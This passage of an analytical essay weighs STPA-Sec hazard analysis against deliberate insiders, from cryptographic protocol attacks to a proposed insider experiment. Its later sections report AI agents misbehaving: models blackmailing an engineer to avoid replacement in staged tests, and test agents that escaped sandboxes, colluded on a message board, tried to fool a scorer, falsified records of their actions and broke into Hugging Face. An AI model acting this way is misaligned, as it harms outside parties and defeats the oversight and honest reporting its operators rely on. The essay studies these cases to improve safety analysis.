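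A covert attack is hard for an outsider, who would need a model of the tank, command of the valve and control of the figure on the caretaker's display. The tank's own controller already has all three, so it could carry out such an attack against the caretaker. Any agent that both runs a process and reports on it is in the same position, which gives its overseers another reason to collect feedback that the agent cannot write.

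### The scenario nobody wrote down

STPA's list of scenarios may be incomplete, as Young and Leveson concede. For accidents, a small gap in the list usually means a small risk. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to flood a room and the designers have blocked 99 of them. They have prevented 99% of accidental floods, but a planner who knows the system as well as they do will use the remaining way every time.

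The best-known account of this difficulty comes from cryptography. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham discuss protocols, which are short exchanges of encrypted messages that let people or machines prove who they are. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet experts found serious flaws in published ones years later. Anderson and Needham attribute this to an opponent who controls the network and can alter any message. They compare designing a protocol to programming Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment, whereas ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong by chance. They write that designers can check for known mistakes, but that "it is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil".

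One of their examples is a protocol that Needham published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for him. Each now seems to have proof that the other is there, since nobody else could have read the numbers.

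Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found an attack on the protocol. Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest Charlie, who re-encrypts her first message for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he passes it to her as his own. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie, who forwards it to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, although he and Alice have both followed the rules exactly. The attack fails if Bob includes his name in his reply, because Alice can then see that it did not come from Charlie.

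Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, notes that Needham and Schroeder stated at the start of their paper that the intruder could interpose a computer in every communication path and alter, copy or replay messages. They did not suppose that the intruder might also be a legitimate user of the protocol. Paulson, who knew Needham, says that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the criticism. His annoyance is understandable, since Lowe's attack depends on Alice choosing to talk to somebody dishonest, and the protocol may have been sound against the opponents its designers had in mind.

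The other long-lived flaw that Anderson and Needham date also involves an insider. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco proposed the protocol in 1982, and Martín Abadi noticed the flaw in 1994. Bob, the legitimate recipient of a signed message from Alice, can remove the outer layer of encryption, encrypt the rest for Charlie and impersonate Alice until the message expires. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that experts who think hard about enemies can still overlook a dishonest participant for a decade or more, much as the designers of the cockpit door did.

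Anderson and Needham also cite evidence for the other side. In surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting blunders in design and management. One bank's cards carried an encrypted PIN with no link to the account number, so a criminal could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw their money with his own PIN. On one prepaid electricity meter's tokens, the amount of money was protected but the price of a unit was not, so a fraudster could make tokens that ran the meter almost for ever. An analyst who asked when it would be unsafe to dispense cash or supply electricity might well have found both mistakes without imagining a skilled attacker. The argument from omitted scenarios is therefore strongest when attackers are skilled and patient planners, and most attackers in those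 surveys were neither skilled nor patient.

How much this matters also depends on the kind of defence. If the designers protect the tank by blocking routes one at a time, with a password for the controller and encryption for the gauge, a planner needs only one route they have missed. The relief valve, like the overflow pipe, works whichever route the attacker takes through the controller or the gauge. But the valve works only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the float works, the relief pipe is open and nobody can add more than 3 units per step. A planner who understands the valve will try to make one of these assumptions false.

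Anderson and Needham give designers rules of thumb, which they call "by no means a complete list". The principle behind them is to be explicit, including about starting assumptions and goals. In an STPA analysis, that would mean writing down, next to each safeguard, what must remain true for it to work and who could make it false. For the relief pipe, the analysis would name the caretaker, because he can reach the pipe with his ladder.

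## What trials and comparisons of these analyses have found

In a 2014 column, Young and Leveson announced a formal comparison of STPA-Sec with real red teams using traditional techniques such as attack trees, which they expected to be finished that spring. It would have been valuable evidence, because a red team starts by thinking like an attacker and STPA-Sec deliberately does not. It is unclear whether they ever published a result. When Yu and colleagues reviewed uses of STPA-Sec seven years later, they listed analyses of a gas turbine, an autonomous space system, small reconnaissance drones, mining trucks and software updates for cars, but no comparison with a red team.

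The US Air Force adopted Young's version of the method. Its chief information officer required all of the service's cyber professionals to learn it, according to a biography from Sustainability Leaders Network. The biography reports no results.

### Students, fault trees and a two-hour limit

The column also claimed that STPA finds everything the traditional techniques find and many more scenarios, apparently with less time and effort. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested part of this claim with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students compared STPA with fault tree analysis and with FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis), which examines how each component could fail and what would follow. Their task was to write safety requirements for software.

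The participants worked in three groups of seven. The systems were a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used every technique once and analysed every system once, so there were nine sessions. The group had two hours of training in the technique before each session and two hours for the analysis itself.

| Average per session | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
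|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements ("recall") | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, and so was the extra time STPA took. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

"Recall" normally means the proportion of existing items that somebody finds. Nobody had a complete list of requirements for these systems, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each technique's requirements by the total that all three techniques produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100%. If two groups had written the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the sum would have been higher. Either the groups never overlapped, which is hard to believe, or the figures only measure how much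 each group wrote. The STPA groups wrote about a third more than the FMEA groups, but the count doesn't show whether the additional requirements were new, correct or important.

The figures for types of requirement probably favor a technique built around control flaws, because the researchers sorted the requirements with a scheme based partly on Leveson's own list of such flaws.

The experiment's timings contradict the column, at least for beginners, since STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA. STPA still produced slightly more per minute, and the time limit may have hurt its results, because the STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes on average.

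Each technique had only three sessions and was used on each system only once, so one unusually able group could have affected the result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that the experiment was small and that students may not represent professionals. They did strengthen it by assigning students to groups at random and not telling them the hypotheses.

They also summarise an earlier aviation comparison, in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and compared the results with those of the industry's standard safety process. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, people and operations. This agrees with the student experiment, although Leveson was evaluating a method she had invented.

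STPA-Sec depends on the claim that STPA draws attention to problems with software and people, and the two studies give this claim some support. Neither study involved an attacker, so they don't show whether the method finds deliberate attacks.

### STPA-Sec against other security methods

Studies that involve attackers are mostly case studies, in which a few researchers apply two or more methods to one system and compare the results. *A system theoretic approach to cybersecurity risks analysis of passenger autonomous vehicles* (Lee, 2018), a master's thesis at MIT, compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, a method based on diagrams of how people use and misuse a system. Lee applied both to a transport service that updates its vehicles' software over the air. STPA-Sec identified additional hazards, especially ones arising between people, organisations and equipment, and led to more effective requirements.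 Lee still recommended CHASSIS for tracking information from creation to deletion, which fits the complaint that STPA-Sec gives too little weight to data.

*Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* (Sidhu, 2019), another MIT thesis, studied a driverless truck being loaded by a manually operated shovel. The analysis concentrated on one command, the shovel operator's command to stop the truck. Sidhu made each unsafe version of that command the goal of an attack tree and found that STPA-Sec with attack trees did better than any single method from a car industry guidebook on cybersecurity. But this compared a combination of two techniques with one technique at a time. A fairer comparison would have been with attack trees combined with another technique, or with attack trees given the same amount of work.

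In both theses, the person who applied the methods also judged which was better. An analyst who has already worked through a system with one method also knows more about it when starting the second. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* avoids the second problem by having two teams independently analyse the same conceptual autonomous ship, one using an extended STPA and the other a method that traces uncontrolled flows of information and energy. But if one team's list is longer, the reason could be the method or the people, and several teams would have to use each method before anyone could tell.

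Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) compared STPA and STPA-Sec with CHASSIS and a security extension of FMEA in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*. In a follow-up on an autonomous boat, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. They also found that threat modelling with data-flow diagrams was the best complement to STPA-Sec of those they tried.

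The result about order runs against Young and Leveson's advice to leave the attacker until late, but it is plausible. Someone who has just imagined a stranger forging the tank's gauge reading may go on to ask how the gauge could produce the same reading by itself. The effect is hard to measure on one boat, because analysts who analyze the boat twice know more the second time, and separate teams differ in skill.

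*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System* (2022) also recommends combining methods. It compares STPA-Sec with the STRIDE checklist and with CORAS, a top-down framework for assessing cyber risk, and suggests using the threats that STRIDE finds as input to the other two. Studies that reach this kind of conclusion suggest that researchers who try STPA-Sec beside other methods tend to want something from those methods as well, though none shows that STPA-Sec is either useless or sufficient on its own.

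The criteria chosen for a comparison can decide its result in advance. An article in the *Journal of Information Warfare* adds governance controls and interaction with an adversary to an STPA-Sec analysis of maritime transport. In tests on scenarios, the new framework was better than conventional cybersecurity approaches at identifying unsafe control actions, mismatched process models, missing feedback and ways for an adversary to cause disruption. The first two criteria are STPA's own concepts. A conventional method doesn't look for unsafe control actions under that name, so it was bound to find fewer. The fourth criterion is fairer because every security method should find ways for an adversary to cause disruption.

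### Attacks that had already happened

Lee also checked the two methods against a real attack on a vehicle and judged that STPA-Sec's recommendations would probably have reduced the risk. The journal article on the same comparison, *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, describes how the researchers behind the attack found a microcontroller in the car's UConnect unit that connected the unit to the vehicle's internal network. *A Systems Theoretic Approach*, a paper on systems that combine computers with physical equipment, tests its framework on Stuxnet.

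Real attacks test a method better than invented ones because the analyst can't tailor them to it. But an analyst who knows how an attack worked can easily write scenarios that include it. Analysts can also make mistakes even with hindsight, as Young and Leveson did about Stuxnet.

A stricter test would use analysts who had never heard of the attack and give them only documents from before it. Researchers could do this for an obscure factory incident, but hardly for Stuxnet. They would also need to include similar systems that nobody had attacked, because otherwise a team that predicted every conceivable attack would get a perfect score.

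### When two analysts disagree

Carlucci and colleagues say that variation between analysts is normal in qualitative safety methods, which are meant to make judgements open to audit rather than to eliminate them. This is a reasonable defence of publishing one analysis, but it is less reassuring to a company that has to rely on one, because an auditor can more easily question an entry than notice that one is missing.

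The variation can be measured by having separate teams analyse the same system. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios for the tank, another lists 24, and 8 appear on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 20, or 40%. If its 24 scenarios are also 40% of all scenarios, the total is about 60. The two teams together have listed 36, so about 24 are still missing.

This estimate, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. That is probably not true of the caretaker who wants a flood. If the method leads both teams to assume that controllers are honest, both will omit him, their lists will look alike, and the estimate will be too low. Agreement between analysts trained in the same method is therefore weak evidence that they have found everything.

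The other way to check an analysis is to compare it with events. Carlucci and colleagues did not try to confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice, which would require data that only AI companies have. They say that examining the AI model alone would not have produced their findings. This argument is persuasive, since testing a model can't reveal that nobody has the authority to restrict it, but they didn't run the two approaches side by side. They also left the hazards unranked, because a ranking made from public documents would look more precise than it was.

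Some of the data needed to check the published loss scenarios exists. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations from monitoring its internal coding agents over five months. Someone with access to those records could sort them by scenario. The cases that matched no scenario would be the most useful, because they would show what the analysis missed.

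### An experiment with a hidden insider

None of these studies tests whether analysts anticipate an insider who hides his purpose and adapts to the safeguards. An experiment on this would need a real system, though it could be small. Researchers could build a copy of a software company's network, sealed off from the internet, with an authorised worker who writes and installs code. The loss to prevent would be the customer database leaving the network.

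Teams of professional analysts would receive the same description, number of hours and budget for safeguards. Their instructions would not mention insiders, because the experiment tests whether the method prompts analysts to think of them.

| Group | Method |
|---|---|
| A | STPA-Sec, with Leveson's question about forged, blocked or leaked information |
| B | The same, plus a question about each controller: what could it do if it wanted the loss, and which of its commands could stop others from correcting it? |
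| C | Threat modelling with STRIDE and attack trees |

The researchers would then install each team's safeguards and have either a red-team member or an AI agent do the worker's job. The worker would be honest in half of the runs and have secret instructions to steal the database in the rest. The staff overseeing the worker would not know which kind of run it was.

Half of the dishonest workers would have to write down a plan before seeing the safeguards and then stick to it. The others could study and probe the safeguards and change their plans. If only the flexible plans succeeded, the weakness would be in coping with attackers who adapt. If both kinds succeeded, the analysts would probably have overlooked the insider altogether.

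Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would check whether its scenarios included the route the worker took. They would need to score this separately from whether the theft succeeded, because a team may foresee a route but choose a poor defence, or block it by luck with a safeguard meant for something else. If Young and Leveson are right that the source doesn't matter, safeguards meant for something else should block some thefts. Their claim would gain strong support if group A stopped as many thefts as group B.

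The researchers should use the honest runs to count how much honest work the safeguards blocked and how often the overseers accused an honest worker. A team that forbade the worker to install any code would stop every theft, but the company could not operate. A review of threat-modelling methods by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University reports a similar problem with one method, Security Cards, which helps people identify almost all types of threat but produces many false positives.

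The experiment would have to be much larger than Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's in Stuttgart, which had three sessions for each technique. If group A's safeguards stopped 30% of the thefts and group B's stopped 60%, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group, with one theft attempt per team, to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Using single analysts instead of teams would reduce the number of people needed. So would having each team analyse several systems, but that would let the team learn what the experiment is about.

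Even a large experiment could only test safeguards against insiders as capable as its red team and AI agent. If they found no way past the safeguards in a week, a more capable agent might still find one in an hour. The AI agent would also be following instructions to steal, and might behave differently from an agent pursuing a goal it picked up in training.

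## What AI agents have done against their operators' instructions

AI agents have broken their operators' rules without being told to, first in staged experiments and then, in July 2026, against a real company. These events are a rough test of whether an analyst can leave motive out of a hazard analysis.

### Models cast as insiders

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could send emails without approval and read sensitive information. The companies gave the models only harmless business goals, according to the paper's highlights as reprinted by beSpacific. The researchers varied whether the company's direction came to conflict with the model's goal and whether the company planned to replace the model. Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reproduces a chart of the four combinations, in which only the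 one with neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement is free of warnings.

Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the best-known scenario from an earlier Anthropic document. The model reads emails implying that the company will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. When Anthropic compared models, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Models from every developer behaved like malicious insiders in at least some cases.

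Those rates come from experiments that the researchers designed so that the model could reach its goal or avoid replacement only by doing harm. They had also shown it the engineer's secret. The experiments therefore resemble STPA's worst-case assumption, applied to the agent rather than to conditions such as the weather. They do not show how often agents will do harm in ordinary work.

An analyst who relied on the chart would have looked for trouble where a model's goal conflicts with its operator's or where the model may be replaced. The agents in July 2026 faced neither problem, but some of them had been given impossible tasks.

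### A test with impossible questions

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program, using only the weakness named in its instructions. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability.

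The tasks include 198 that no model has solved, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Some of these are unintentionally impossible because the named weakness does not lead to the flag.

Agents that got stuck began to explore their surroundings. They all had access to a store of software packages, and they found that they could use it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained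 to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI offers to the public.

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and eventually got into the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test.

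OpenAI had received several warnings before this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights over the package store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
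| 4–6 July | Their traffic knocked out the store | Staff took it offline, found the intrusion and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI let the tests resume |
| 11–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | They broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the Hugging Face connection, and they stopped the test |

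Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when they were repairing the store in early July.

### Why the agents joined in

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to reconstruct the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and the agents broke into another company in the attempt. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the reconstructed flags would have passed. In STPA's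 terms, the agents had a false process model of the scorer.

METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. OpenAI instead describes the motive as cheating by looking for the answers. METR's account fits better with the fact that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's figures are uncertain, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the agents and METR's staff had no time to check its work in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about.

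The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is stronger. METR could read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, in which one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally had some effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because that would be social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

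A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If malice requires wanting the harm, the attack was not malicious. The agents resemble the caretaker who sells the stored water and accepts the risk of a flood. They broke in deliberately without aiming to damage Hugging Face, but they had stopped serving the purpose of their job.

The cooperation among these agents is evidence against the hope that agents, like employees, will find it hard to conspire. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others, and METR noticed none that benefited without contributing. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate, which may explain much of this. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the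 board, so these results cover only agents that had found one another.

### Insiders to one company and strangers to the other

The control structure below shows the intended links as single lines and the links that nobody at OpenAI intended as double lines.

```
        OPENAI'S RESEARCHERS AND INCIDENT STAFF
   tasks,         |          ^  scores, records of work,
   stop command   v          |  security alerts
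            AGENTS UNDER TEST  <====>  OTHER AGENTS
   commands       |          ^  results
                  v          |
        TARGET PROGRAMS AND SHARED PACKAGE STORE
                  ||
- - - - - - - - - || - - - - - -  edge of OpenAI's systems
                  vv
              HUGGING FACE'S SERVERS
```

For an analyst at OpenAI, the agents hold an authorised role, because OpenAI created them, gave them tasks and issued their credentials for the package store. The analyst has to decide how much bad behaviour to assume of them. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

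To an analyst at Hugging Face, the same agents are outsiders in the system's environment. Anyone may upload a dataset to the site, so the worst-case assumption already covers a hostile dataset as a disturbance. Once the agents were running commands on the company's servers, they were outsiders who had hijacked a controller. Hugging Face could only have seen them as outsiders. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model or whose. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this the victim's view, to which OpenAI added the missing details five days later.

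Hugging Face lies outside OpenAI's system boundary because OpenAI's designers do not control it, but they still have to protect it, as a nuclear plant's designers must protect the city downwind. OpenAI's analyst would therefore have to count harm to other companies as a loss. The hazard would be that an agent can act on computers outside its test, and the analyst would have to treat every company on the internet as a possible victim.

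Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by its models at three real organisations, during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. These models too were authorised to act in their operator's systems but not in those of the organisations they broke into.

### Recommendations that leave motive out

An analyst working through the third step of STPA for the July case could write these entries without asking what any agent wanted.

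| Control action | Who gives it | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the test | OpenAI's incident staff | Not given while agents are acting outside their sandboxes |
| Resume the test | OpenAI's incident staff and researchers | Given before anyone knows how the agents have been communicating |
| Reward a result in training | OpenAI's training process | Given when the model got the result by going beyond its task |
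| Cancel a login credential | Its owner, or Hugging Face | Not given after the credential has become public |

The entries are ordinary, though easy to write with hindsight, and OpenAI's records show that the first three happened. On the third, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded a model for exploiting its surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

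Most of OpenAI's security measures follow from entries like these. It is restricting its research computers to approved destinations, with independent layers of control so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out. Monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also deciding who may order a pause. Carlucci and colleagues found no one named as responsible for this in AI companies' public documents. Alerting staff and reaching a decision would take about an hour, plus the time to act. The agents took 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face, so this would have been fast enough in July, but a later model may need less time.

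Hugging Face's response is the better test, because the company had to act before it knew the attacker's identity or motive. It closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, tightened its controls and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day. OpenAI's later explanation gave it no reason to undo any of this. The source of the disruption did not matter to Hugging Face's repairs, as Young and Leveson would have predicted.

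### Where the motive changes the advice

Knowing the motive gives OpenAI more useful measures, such as finding and removing the impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no model had solved, so removing those would probably have led far fewer agents to look for another way. An analyst who left motive out might have strengthened the sandbox and kept the tasks.

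Knowing the motive can also suggest a remedy that spoils the test. If OpenAI had told the agents that nobody would check how they obtained their flags, they would have had no reason to study the scorer, and Hugging Face might have been spared. But agents could then have submitted reconstructed flags, making the scores worthless. Switching on the check and describing it truthfully would protect the scores, but agents with impossible tasks would have as much reason to deceive the scorer as before.

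Monitoring the agents' written reasoning is the measure that depends most on their motives. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, but it is plausible because the agents described their cheating openly. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. About 7% of the agents in METR's sample had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in small tests, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. Agents that wanted to mislead their overseers would have a reason to disguise it, and the monitor could then miss them, though the network restrictions would still apply.

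A safeguard that cannot take purpose into account may also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company had to use a model it could run on its own machines.

Purpose matters again when people decide who is to blame. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, and points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The agents' actions and the necessary repairs would have been the same in either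 case.

The agents' reasons are now better documented than those of the people who supervised them. In CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), Leveson's method for analysing accidents, investigators ask why each controller's decisions seemed right at the time. Here they would ask why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI's account gives the staff's advice but not their reasons, although the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. METR could not supply those reasons, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should cover those origins and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with them.
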